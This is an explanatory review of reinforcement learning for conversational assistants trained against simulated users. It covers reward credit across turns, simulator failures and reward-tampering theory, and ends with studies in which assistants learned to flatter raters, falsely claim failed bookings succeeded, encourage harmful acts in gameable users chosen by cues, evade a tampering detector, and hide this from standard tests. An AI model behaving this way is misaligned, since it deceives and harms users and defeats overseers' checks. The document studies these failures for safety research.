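| SearchGym | Answer a question using web search | By default, a model compares the answer with the stored one |
| IntentionGym | Ask about missing details in a vague request | A separate model call checks the question against a list of details |
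| PersuadeGym | Change the user's mind | The simulated user states its new stance |

Qian and colleagues describe task completion in their environments as strictly rule-based. This is literally true of FunctionGym, which has no language-model user, but in several of the others a model compares the agent's answer with the stored one. The model can make mistakes, such as accepting "violin" when the answer was "viola", but anyone can find them by checking the stored answer. PersuadeGym has no stored answer to check, because the user's stance exists only in what the model writes.

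IntentionGym comes closest to a decoupled design. It uses one model call to write the user's reply without access to the list of details, and a separate call to score the question using the list.

### Dividing the reward among turns

In most of these environments, many useful turns earn nothing. Suppose the assistant asks three good questions in TelepathyGym and then guesses correctly. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Qian and colleagues consider four ways to turn them into values $\tilde r_t$ for the individual turns, shown here with their settings of $\gamma = 0.8$ and $k = 2$:

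| Method | Formula for $\tilde r_t$ | First question | Second question | Third question | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $r_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equalized | $c$, the same for every turn | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| Reward-to-go | $\sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-t}r_j$ | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Exponential mapping | $0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{1-e^{-kr_t}}{1-e^{-k}}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The whole conversation also needs a score, which is either the plain sum (1 in this example) or the discounted sum (0.51, because the guess came on the fourth turn). The advantage of each turn is then

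$$A_t = \frac{\tilde r_t - \mu}{\sigma + \eta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole-conversation scores in the group, and $\eta$ is a small constant. With the naive method, the three questions fall below the group's mean whenever any rollout succeeds. Training then discourages the questions that made the guess possible. Qian and colleagues dropped this method because training quickly collapsed.

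Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters were trained on five of the environments and tested on all eight. With equalized turns, the larger model averaged 0.565 with the discounted sum and 0.508 with the plain sum. The smaller model averaged 0.527 and 0.466, up from 0.293 before training. With the discounted sum, switching from equalized turns to either of the other two methods lowered the average by less than 0.04.

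These averages are a poor measure of persuasion, because PersuadeGym supplies only 42 of the 1,010 test tasks, while TravelGym supplies 471. Training with equalized turns and the discounted sum raised the smaller model's PersuadeGym score from 0.405 to 0.464, a modest gain compared with FunctionGym, where its score rose from 0.077 to 0.333. GPT-4o-mini also outscored GPT-4o on PersuadeGym, 0.532 to 0.377, even though GPT-4o guessed correctly in 85% of TelepathyGym tasks and GPT-4o-mini in only 5%. Forty-two statements are too few for a firm ranking, but changing this simulated user's mind seems to require something other than general ability.

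### Warm-up, stronger simulators and real people

Before reinforcement learning, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 1,000 high-scoring conversations in which GPT-4o had played both the assistant and the user. Models given this supervised warm-up started higher and kept improving, with gains of more than 100% in some environments, while models without it stopped improving early. A warm-up is probably especially useful when the reward depends on a particular event, since an untrained model may never bring that event about.

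The choice of simulated user mattered less. One training run needs about four million calls to the user model, so the main experiments used the open model Qwen3-32B as the user in training and kept GPT-4o for testing. What the assistant learned with Qwen3-32B carried over to the different user model. Training with GPT-4o as the user gave somewhat better results, but Qian and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4o was then the user in both training and testing. The experiment therefore can't establish whether a stronger simulator is better in itself.

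Finally, five doctoral students in computer science replaced GPT-4o as the user in TelepathyGym and TurtleGym. In TelepathyGym, the smaller model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78, and the larger model's from 0.56 to 0.78. In TurtleGym, the smaller model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The students had been told not to reveal the answers, but they gave hints, such as that an event happened in the past "but not that far", where GPT-4o had answered only yes, no or maybe. So the scores rose at least partly because the hints made the games easier. The students played only games with a stored answer. Nobody tested whether an assistant trained in PersuadeGym persuades people, or what kind of arguments it uses on them.

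### Simulated users forget what they wanted

A simulated user can correctly report that its goal has been met only if it keeps track of that goal. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated customer that accepts a refund in store credit against its instructions. If the customer's "thank you, that's everything" were the reward, the assistant would receive full reward for a refund the customer was supposed to refuse.

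Mehri and colleagues read about 50 conversations between assistants and users simulated by models with seven or eight billion parameters, and sorted the users' failures into five types. In the most common type (33%), the user confused parts of the goal, for example by returning two items instead of returning one and exchanging the other. In 23% of the failures, the user contradicted its brief, for example by inventing credit card details it was not supposed to have. In another 21%, the user ended the conversation too early or never ended it. In the rest, the user ran out of turns (12%) or focused on one part of the goal and neglected the others (11%).

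To measure the problem on a larger scale, they split each goal into components and had a language model update each one's status after every turn. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the untrained simulators on τ-bench's retail tasks, attempted or completed 99.6% of its task objectives but followed only 46.1% of its behavioural rules, such as revealing little about itself. The second figure is rough, because a single lapse counts as breaking a rule for good and human annotators agreed with the model's judgments on rules only 72.7% of the time. Still, the gap suggests that a simulated user's claim to have finished is more trustworthy about its task objectives than about its behavioural rules.

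Showing the simulator its updated list of components before each reply usually helped. Training it with GRPO to follow its goal also helped, raising the average success rate by up to 14.1 percentage points. But on the hardest set of goals, the training lowered an eight-billion-parameter simulator's consistency with its own profile from 73.6% to 59.0%, while raising its success on task objectives from 86.1% to 99.7%.

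The assistant's wording also affects how well the simulated user remembers. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, gave simulated users 500 long booking plans with fallbacks, such as trying five car models in order and moving on once one is available. They scripted which bookings would succeed, so nearly all deviations came from the simulated user. When the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, a 235-billion-parameter simulator followed 62.8% of the plans exactly. In one case, it stopped trying to book a taxi after three of the five car models and went on to the restaurant. When the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, which served as the simulator's memory, the same simulator followed 92.8% of the plans exactly.

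Training changes the assistant's wording, so if the reward is the user's claim to be finished, an assistant could raise it with messages that make the user lose track of what is missing. Neither Teja and colleagues nor Mehri and colleagues trained an assistant on such claims, so their results show the vulnerability but not an assistant exploiting it.

Keeping a list doesn't always help a simulator recognise success. Teja and colleagues had a simulator record which options it had tried and which remained, but not whether the last attempt had worked. In 252 of the 500 runs, it booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other cars on the list. Only 35.0% of the plans succeeded, compared with 72.6% for the same simulator and assistant without the list. Adding the outcome of each attempt and the next step raised this to 93.2%. The same method lowered a 32-billion-parameter simulator's success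 rate from 25.2% to 16.8%.

### Stopping too late and too early

Prompted language models are especially bad at ending conversations. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues replayed real conversations and checked whether simulators stopped where the person had stopped. They measured this with the F1 score, which is 100 when a simulator stops at every real ending and nowhere else. GPT-4o scored 1.4, and the best of the four prompted assistant models, GPT-4o-mini, scored 15.3. UserLM-8b, a much smaller model fine-tuned to write the human side of conversations, scored 63.5. In Suh and colleagues' tests on other conversations, role-playing simulators almost never sent the stop signal, while the simulator fine-tuned on human messages usually stopped when the person had.

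Naous, Laban and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' training as assistants, which persists when the prompt tells them to be users. In another of their tests, the assistant said it couldn't answer the user's question and offered to help with something else. GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to its original question 71% of the time, while UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time. The paper suggests that models trained to please their conversation partner accept such offers too easily, which would also explain the store credit.

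A rare stop signal makes a poor reward for GRPO. Suppose the simulated user ends 2% of conversations, independently of one another, and each ending earns a reward of 1. A group of eight rollouts then has about an 85% chance (0.98⁸) of containing no ending, and the assistant learns nothing from such a group. In the remaining groups, the assistant learns to repeat whatever happened to make the simulator stop.

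Simulated users also stop too early. *Flipping the Dialogue* measures endings in open-ended chat, but in customer service the assistant often still has to act after the user's last message. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) records a retail customer who authorised a change to an order and sent the stop signal in the same message, so the assistant never got a turn to make the change. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, describes callers who give the necessary information and hang up at once. In the flight example, the customer might say "yes, add the bag, bye", and a reward based on the user's claim would count the booking as a success although the bag was never added.

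### Letting the user end the conversation but not score it

A common compromise is to let the simulated user's claim end the conversation and have something else decide whether the conversation succeeded. Suh and colleagues used judges for this in their experiments, and Zhou and colleagues used the τ-bench database check. *STT-Arena* also includes impossible tasks, where any claim of completion would be false. On these tasks, a separate judge passes the assistant only if it recognises that the task can't be done and tells the user.

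Under this arrangement, an assistant gains nothing by falsely claiming to have finished. But the simulated user still determines when the assistant has to stop working, and ending the conversation too early can now deprive the assistant of a reward it was about to earn. For example, a simulated customer may tend to hang up while giving permission to book a ticket. An assistant that asks for permission then fails the database check because it has no chance to book, whereas one that books without asking passes. If this happened often enough, training would teach the assistant to skip the confirmation.

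*EVA-Bench* deals with early endings by checking the simulated caller as well as the assistant. A model flags calls in which the caller hung up too soon, withheld necessary information or repeated requests that the assistant had already fulfilled. *EVA-Bench* tested this model on real simulator failures that people had labelled. A training program could use a similar check to discard these rollouts before comparing the rest.

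*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, lets the assistant, but not the simulated user, end the conversation. The assistant does so with a completion marker or a tool call, and otherwise the run stops after at most ten further user messages. A customer can therefore say yes and goodbye in one message without preventing the booking. The assistant has to judge whether anything is left to do, and if the reward comes from a check of the outcome, stopping too soon lowers the reward of the model that made the mistake.

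## Why a score the assistant can influence invites reward hacking

In a coupled design, the assistant can raise its reward by serving the simulated user better or by changing how the user scores the service. For example, if the customer wants a flight with a checked bag, adding the bag satisfies the customer and raises the score. But the customer may be just as satisfied if the assistant only writes "Your bag is all taken care of, and you've been a pleasure to help" without adding it. The reward is a single number that doesn't record why the customer was satisfied.

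### From the message to the score

The assistant's message is meant to affect the booking, which then affects the user's state and, through it, the score. The user's state is whatever affects its judgment when it gives the score, such as its mood, its trust in the assistant and its beliefs about the booking. The message can also affect the user's state directly.

Because the simulated user is frozen, its state is in the text it reads, including any stored thoughts or scores. Naous and colleagues write one turn of their simulated user as

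$$P(z_{t+1}, u_{t+1} \mid c_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid c_t)\, P(u_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}, c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the conversation up to and including the assistant's latest message, $z_{t+1}$ is the private evaluation with its rating, and $u_{t+1}$ is the visible reply. The assistant's message is part of $c_t$, so it affects the rating, and the rating affects the reply. RLVER's emotion score also feeds into the next reply. An assistant that lifts the mood early may therefore get an easier partner for the rest of the conversation as well as a higher score.

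Some of the weakness comes from making the simulator realistic. Naous and colleagues restrict its private thoughts to faults that a user could notice, such as bad formatting or a skipped instruction. Real users have the same limitation, but it means that the assistant loses no reward for a well-hidden mistake.

Wang and colleagues foresaw that their assistant might overfit to quirks of the simulator. They added entropy regularisation, which encourages varied output, and a loss that trains the assistant to imitate highly rewarded replies. Variety may stop the assistant from settling on one trick too soon, but the reward still depends on the simulated user's mood, which the assistant can influence.

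### Tampering with the scorer or with its information

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can interfere with the process that produces its reward. The agent can change the rule that turns information into a reward (reward function tampering), or it can corrupt the information the rule receives (input tampering), as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

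Their running example is a grid in which the agent should collect diamonds. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, and the agent can have this corrected by visiting the user. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. The best plan for a standard reinforcement learning agent is to set both rewards to +1 and then collect all the rocks and diamonds.

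The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's actions, the things they can affect and the reward. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a directed path from an action to a reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard agent *may* have an incentive to tamper with its reward function or the function's inputs. They say "may" because an arrow shows only that one thing can depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. For instance, an assistant would gain nothing by flattering a simulated user that gave everyone full marks.

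The false claim about the bag is a fairly clear case of input tampering, because the customer's information no longer matches the booking. Flattery is harder to classify. It looks like reward function tampering if the customer's mood counts as part of the scorer, and like ordinary gaming of a poor measure if the designers chose to measure it. The effect on training is the same under either classification, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the choice depends on which part of the environment one treats as the reward function.

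One proposed remedy is to have the agent judge future events by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. To remove the incentive completely, the agent must also plan as if the present function would govern all its later actions, and the reward must depend only on the state of the world. The reward function must also be private, meaning that it can't directly affect what happens next. A coupled design breaks this last condition because the simulated user's state produces the score and also shapes the next message. Fixing the user's standards at the start would not be enough if its mood still affected the conversation being scored.

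### When the user's standards change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the scorer's changing state mathematically. At step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$ and the person is in cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action $a_t$ can change both. The same event can then earn different rewards depending on which cognitive state is used to judge it. The table shows three of the eight objectives they compare, with the kind of reward from this literature that each most resembles.

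| Objective | Total reward | Whose standards apply | Similar reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The user's at each turn | Ratings given after every message |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The user's at the end | A survey after the conversation |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The user's at the start | A judge applying the original brief |

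RLVER's reward is closer to the real-time objective than it looks, because the final emotion score adds up changes that the simulated user judged based on its mood at the time.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later exposure at +100. Under the real-time objective, the AI's total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third. Under the final objective, manipulation is rewarded even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob scores every exposure, including the first.

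Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for the real-time objective. They assume a finite world with deterministic transitions, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the AI could get without ever causing it, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. The theorem doesn't specify how long that is, so it doesn't show that manipulation increases total reward within the five or ten turns of a typical training conversation. A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety either, because in their clickbait example the AI gains reward immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

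Scoring the assistant by the preferences the user started with doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained in simulated conversations to satisfy a client's initial preferences. If the client at first endorses unhealthy thought patterns, training rewards the chatbot for encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them.

Sometimes the system is also meant to influence the user, as when RLVER trains its assistant to change the user's mood. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how the person would have developed without the AI, which includes both consolation and manipulation. They argue that the formal structure alone may not be enough to determine which kind of influence is legitimate. An emotion score doesn't distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence either.

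### What one flattering message does in GRPO

Suppose that four conversations about the same booking, A to D, score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and that the scores reflect the quality of service. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so conversation C has an advantage of (0.4 − 0.5)/0.224 = −0.45. Now suppose the assistant in C had also complimented the customer, raising the score to 0.6 without improving the service.

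| Conversation | Honest score | Advantage | Score with flattery in C | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.8 | +1.15 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.6 | +0.23 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.6 | +0.23 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

Training now makes the assistant's messages in C more likely, when it would have made them less likely. Every token in a conversation shares the same advantage, so the mediocre service gets as much credit as the compliment. Conversation B, whose score of 0.6 was not inflated, loses half its advantage.

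If the assistant flatters in all four conversations, the advantages return to what they would be without flattery, but the assistant can't stop flattering without a penalty. With scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, leaving out the compliment in conversation C would lower its advantage from −0.45 to −0.96.

### Asking about a reply the user never received

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action that can affect the scorer from the action that the scorer evaluates. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. This sense of decoupling differs from that of a decoupled design, because the same supervisor can still both experience the actions and score them.

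The feedback is *approval*, a judgment of how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences. Because approval already accounts for these consequences, training maximises only the immediate score.

In an invented example, the assistant is equally likely to produce a plain reply, which deserves a rating of 0.6, and a flattering one, which deserves 0.4. Receiving the flattering reply improves the user's mood and adds 0.3 to the next rating it gives. With ordinary feedback, the flattering reply gets 0.7 and beats the plain reply's 0.6. With decoupled approval, the user has received flattery half the time, regardless of which reply it is rating. The average ratings are then 0.75 for the plain reply and 0.55 for the flattering one, so the plain reply keeps its lead of 0.2.

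The proof for policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO and GRPO belong, follows the same logic. Let $k$ be the action rated, $v(s,k)$ its true approval in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the distortion caused by the action carried out. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[v(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

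The last term splits into two factors because the actions are independent. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1, so the distortion disappears from the update on average. For Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimated differences in value between actions converge to the true differences in approval.

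They tested the methods in a three-dimensional apple-collecting game, where the feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0. Agents trained on approval with Q-learning tampered in 26% of episodes without decoupling and 12% with it. Agents trained with policy gradients tampered in 18% and 6%, and the decoupled one earned 13.7. An agent with a secure reward also crossed the tampering threshold in 6% of episodes and earned 14.8. Much of the improvement thus came from short-sighted training on approval, even without decoupling. Penalising the standard agent with a learned tampering detector failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time.

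The proofs assume accurate approval and a distortion that adds the same amount to the supervisor's rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for themselves. A message arguing that brief answers are best would also violate it, by raising the ratings of brief replies only. Decoupling can't help if the simulated user likes flattery, because the approval itself is then wrong. The user may give the flattering reply 0.7 as soon as it reads that reply as a candidate.

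In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply short-sighted training on approval to language models. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to choose an action in order to control later states or rewards. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, but MONA didn't.

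In a conversation, MONA would remove the assistant's reason to use the first turn to make the user more receptive in the fourth. GRPO with one reward per conversation keeps that reason, because it credits the opening message with everything that follows. But Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot fix sycophancy within a single reply, where telling users what they want to hear earns approval immediately. The approval must also come from a forecast of the action's usefulness, because multi-step reward hacking can return if approval depends on observed outcomes.

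### How far simulated and real reward can differ

Even an assistant that exploits nothing will perform differently with real users if the simulator is inaccurate. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, a different team from the one behind RLVER, bound this sim-to-real gap for a fixed assistant $\pi$:

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)|\;\le\;R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

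- $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ are the assistant's expected total rewards with real and simulated users.
- $H$ is the number of turns, and $i$ counts them from 0.
- $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward for one turn.
- $\delta_i$ is the simulator's error at turn $i$. For a given conversation and assistant message, it adds up the differences between the probabilities that a real user and the simulator assign to each possible reply. It then averages this sum over the conversations that $\pi$ has with real users. It is 0 for a perfect simulator and 2 for one whose replies never overlap with real ones.

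An error at turn $i$ can affect the reward for that turn and every later one, which explains the factor $H-i$. The proof bounds the difference between the real and simulated conversations. Each turn adds at most $\delta_i$ to this difference, and feeding both sets of conversations to the same simulator can't increase it further. If the error is the same at every turn, the bound grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

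The theorem assumes that one reward function scores both kinds of conversation. In a coupled design, the simulator supplies its own score $\hat r$ in place of the score $r$ that a real user would give. The following extension is derived here and does not appear in the paper. Write the scorer as a superscript and split the gap in two:

$$J^{\,r}_{\text{real}}-J^{\,\hat r}_{\text{sim}}=\big(J^{\,r}_{\text{real}}-J^{\,\hat r}_{\text{real}}\big)+\big(J^{\,\hat r}_{\text{real}}-J^{\,\hat r}_{\text{sim}}\big)$$

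The second bracket compares different users under the same scorer, so the theorem applies, provided $\hat r$ also stays within $R_{\max}$. The first compares two scorers on the same real conversations. Its size is at most the sum of $\rho_i=\mathbb{E}\,|r-\hat r|$, the expected difference between the two scores at turn $i$. Together,

$$|J^{\,r}_{\text{real}}-J^{\,\hat r}_{\text{sim}}|\;\le\;R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i+\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\rho_i.$$

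In a four-turn conversation with rewards between 0 and 1, suppose each turn has a simulator error of 0.1 and a score error of 0.2. The first term is (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 0.1 = 1.0 and the added term is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so in the worst case the simulated total could be off by as much as 1.8 out of a possible 4. Errors in opposite directions could make the actual gap much smaller.

Many designs give a single reward at the end, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues do in their experiments. The same reasoning then gives a bound of $R_{\max}\sum_i\delta_i$ plus one score error. With these numbers, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 out of a possible 1.

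### Training changes the errors that matter

The bound holds for every assistant, but $\delta_i$ and $\rho_i$ are averages over one assistant's conversations. Suppose the simulated user scores everything correctly except messages containing a certain reassuring phrase, which it overrates by 0.8. An assistant that uses the phrase in 1% of its messages has an average score error of 0.008 per turn, which a developer could reasonably ignore. Training rewards the phrase, and once every message contains it, the error is 0.8 per turn. The value measured for the old assistant therefore can't be used in the bound for the new one.

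A guarantee about the result of training would need a bound $B$ on the gap that holds for every assistant that training could produce. Let $\hat\pi$ be the assistant with the highest simulated reward and $\pi^*$ the one that real users would score highest. The simulated reward can overrate $\hat\pi$ by at most $B$ and underrate $\pi^*$ by at most $B$, so

$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*)-2B.$$

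With $B$ = 1.8, the trained assistant could fall 3.6 points short of the best one on a four-point scale, so the guarantee is nearly useless. Even this guarantee holds only if the simulator is accurate on every message the assistant might learn to write. Testing the simulator on ordinary conversations can't show that it is, because messages that exploit it may be rare or absent until training makes them common.

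### Which paths another source of reward closes

Replacing the user's score with another source of reward closes some of the paths.

| Path from the assistant's message to the reward | User's own score | Separate judge | Ground-truth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the user's state to its score | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Through the message's wording to a model that reads it | Open | Open | Closed |
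| Through the user's replies to a model that reads them | Open | Open | Closed |
| Through the user's replies to what the assistant does next, and so to the outcome | Open | Open | Open |

A separate judge still reads the user's pleased replies, and the assistant can also write replies that appeal directly to the judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports how a model trained to write human-like conversation exploited a three-billion-parameter judge that took no part in the dialogue. The model wrote implausibly long replies, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All the tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive for the project to use in training.

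A judge that scores against the original brief also has the weakness of Carroll and colleagues' initial objective. If the customer learns during the conversation that a later flight suits them better, the judge may penalise the assistant for booking it.

Flattery and false claims about the bag don't affect the score if a program compares the final booking with the correct one, though wording can matter again if a language model makes the comparison. But the booking still depends on what the simulated user reveals, what it agrees to and when it leaves. An assistant could learn phrasings that make the simulator reveal more of its brief than a real customer would, and the booking would then be correct for a reason that doesn't apply to real customers.

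*LOGIGEN* (2026), a project that generates tasks with checkable outcomes, found this kind of overfitting. It trained agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user and tested them with both that model and GPT-4.1. When the training simulator ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies nearly deterministic, the agent's training reward kept rising while its performance with GPT-4.1 got worse. At a temperature of 1.0, the replies varied more and the agent did much better with GPT-4.1.

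## Manipulation and deception learned from simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether an assistant rewarded for user approval would go beyond flattery and lie to users or encourage them to harm themselves. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the team repeated them on Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All four models date from 2024.

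Most of the simulated users in these experiments were *gameable*, meaning that an assistant could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Companies still have reasons to train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect, track customer satisfaction, and help an assistant adapt to each person.

### Repeated training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Each round of training starts with the current assistant talking to simulated users. A language model takes the user's perspective and rates each of the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. The program reads off the probability $p(k)$ that this model gives to each rating $k$ and computes the expected rating,

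$$\hat r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k).$$

If the model gives a 7 and an 8 equal probability, the message scores 7.5. A conversation with two assistant messages gets the average of their scores.

Of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest scores get a thumbs up and the ten with the lowest get a thumbs down. The program discards the other 140. Williams and colleagues first tried asking the rating model directly for an occasional thumbs up or down, but models followed that instruction very badly.

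The assistant then trains on the 20 labelled conversations using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. KTO doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated assistant holds new conversations, and the process repeats until the ratings stop rising.

The labels are relative, so ten of the 160 conversations in each round get a thumbs up, even if the assistant behaved well in all of them. If slightly indulgent replies please users most, training makes such replies more common, and the next round's top ten then come from a more indulgent assistant.

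### What the assistant learned in four settings

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for 28 sub-environments, such as gambling, smoking and hotel reservations. No situation appeared twice in training, so the assistant couldn't succeed by memorising them.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Opening situations | Assistant messages per conversation | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
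| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | Encouraging harmful habits and plans |
| Booking help | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | Hiding failed bookings |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | Nudging users towards harmful choices |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | Agreeing with extreme views |

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. Before training, the Llama model almost always behaved acceptably, apart from some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The Gemma-2 models, including the largest, also became significantly more harmful.

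In therapy talk, the assistant reads notes about a user and a message describing a problem. One user is a pharmacist who keeps buying lottery tickets and is thinking of selling medication from the pharmacy to pay for more tickets. The trained assistant calls her plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices.

In the advice setting, users are unsure about trying something harmful for the first time. After the assistant's first message, a model estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the program uses it to draw the outcome at random. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their next rating. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. On political questions, the original model already tended to agree with the user, and training strengthened that tendency.

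The booking setting is closest to the flight example. A user asks for a ticket and the assistant calls a booking tool, which always fails. The user sees neither the call nor the error message and, according to the rating prompt, dislikes errors. A false claim of success therefore tends to get a higher rating than an honest report of the failure. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking about the weather in New York, or requested more details as if it had never called the tool.

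The instructions made this deception easier. They were to give users a great experience and handle errors gracefully, and they included a note that users would not learn of an error unless the assistant mentioned it. So the assistant did not have to discover that a lie would go unnoticed. But the untrained model had the same instructions, so they can't explain the change during training.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

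Williams and colleagues mixed gameable users with users who wanted honest help, because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone in therapy would reward bad advice. In the overspending scenarios, for instance, the rating prompts make gameable users favor replies that approve of the decision to overspend and non-gameable users favor replies that advise against it. The assistant can't see these prompts, but its notes describe gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

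Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the others appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell. An assistant trained with 10% gameable users was tested on a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. It told him to take a small hit when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but warned him against relapsing when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

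A simple calculation explains why rarity offers little protection. Suppose an encouraging reply earns 9 from a gameable user and 2 from anyone else, while a cautious reply earns 3 and 8. If the assistant puts the probability that a user is gameable at $p$, encouragement earns more on average when

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 3p + 8(1-p),$$

which means $p > 0.5$. With no information about the user, $p$ is 0.02 and caution wins easily. Now suppose a certain phrase appears in the notes of 95% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Among users whose notes contain the phrase, the share who are gameable is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0098), or about 66%. Encouraging these users now earns more, although 98% of all users would penalise it.

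Follow-up experiments used other cues, with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use gullibility, possibly because describing a user as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.

In one experiment, the only cues to a user's type were subtle hints in the opening message. The assistant struggled to tell users apart in one turn but had no trouble in two. In another, the openings were identical, so the assistant could learn a user's type only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with non-gameable users. Longer conversations thus let the assistant find out whom it could exploit, and its mistakes also harmed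 users who wanted honest advice.

Whether the harm stays limited to these users depends on how well the assistant can identify them. When it can't, it may become more agreeable with everyone, as happened in the study by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, where the assistant couldn't tell which users wanted validation.

### Standard tests miss the change

Williams and colleagues tested their trained assistants with two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much an assistant's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the assistant completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each.

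Many assistants scored about the same on the tests as before training, even when all their training users had been gameable. The therapy assistant trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from before training. This assistant behaves badly when it sees signs of a gameable user, and the tests don't contain those signs. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger brings out, although here the trigger emerged from ordinary optimisation, without an attacker.

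The tests missed the harm even though it carried over easily to sub-environments left out of training, and sometimes to entirely different settings. For example, an assistant trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about failed bookings.

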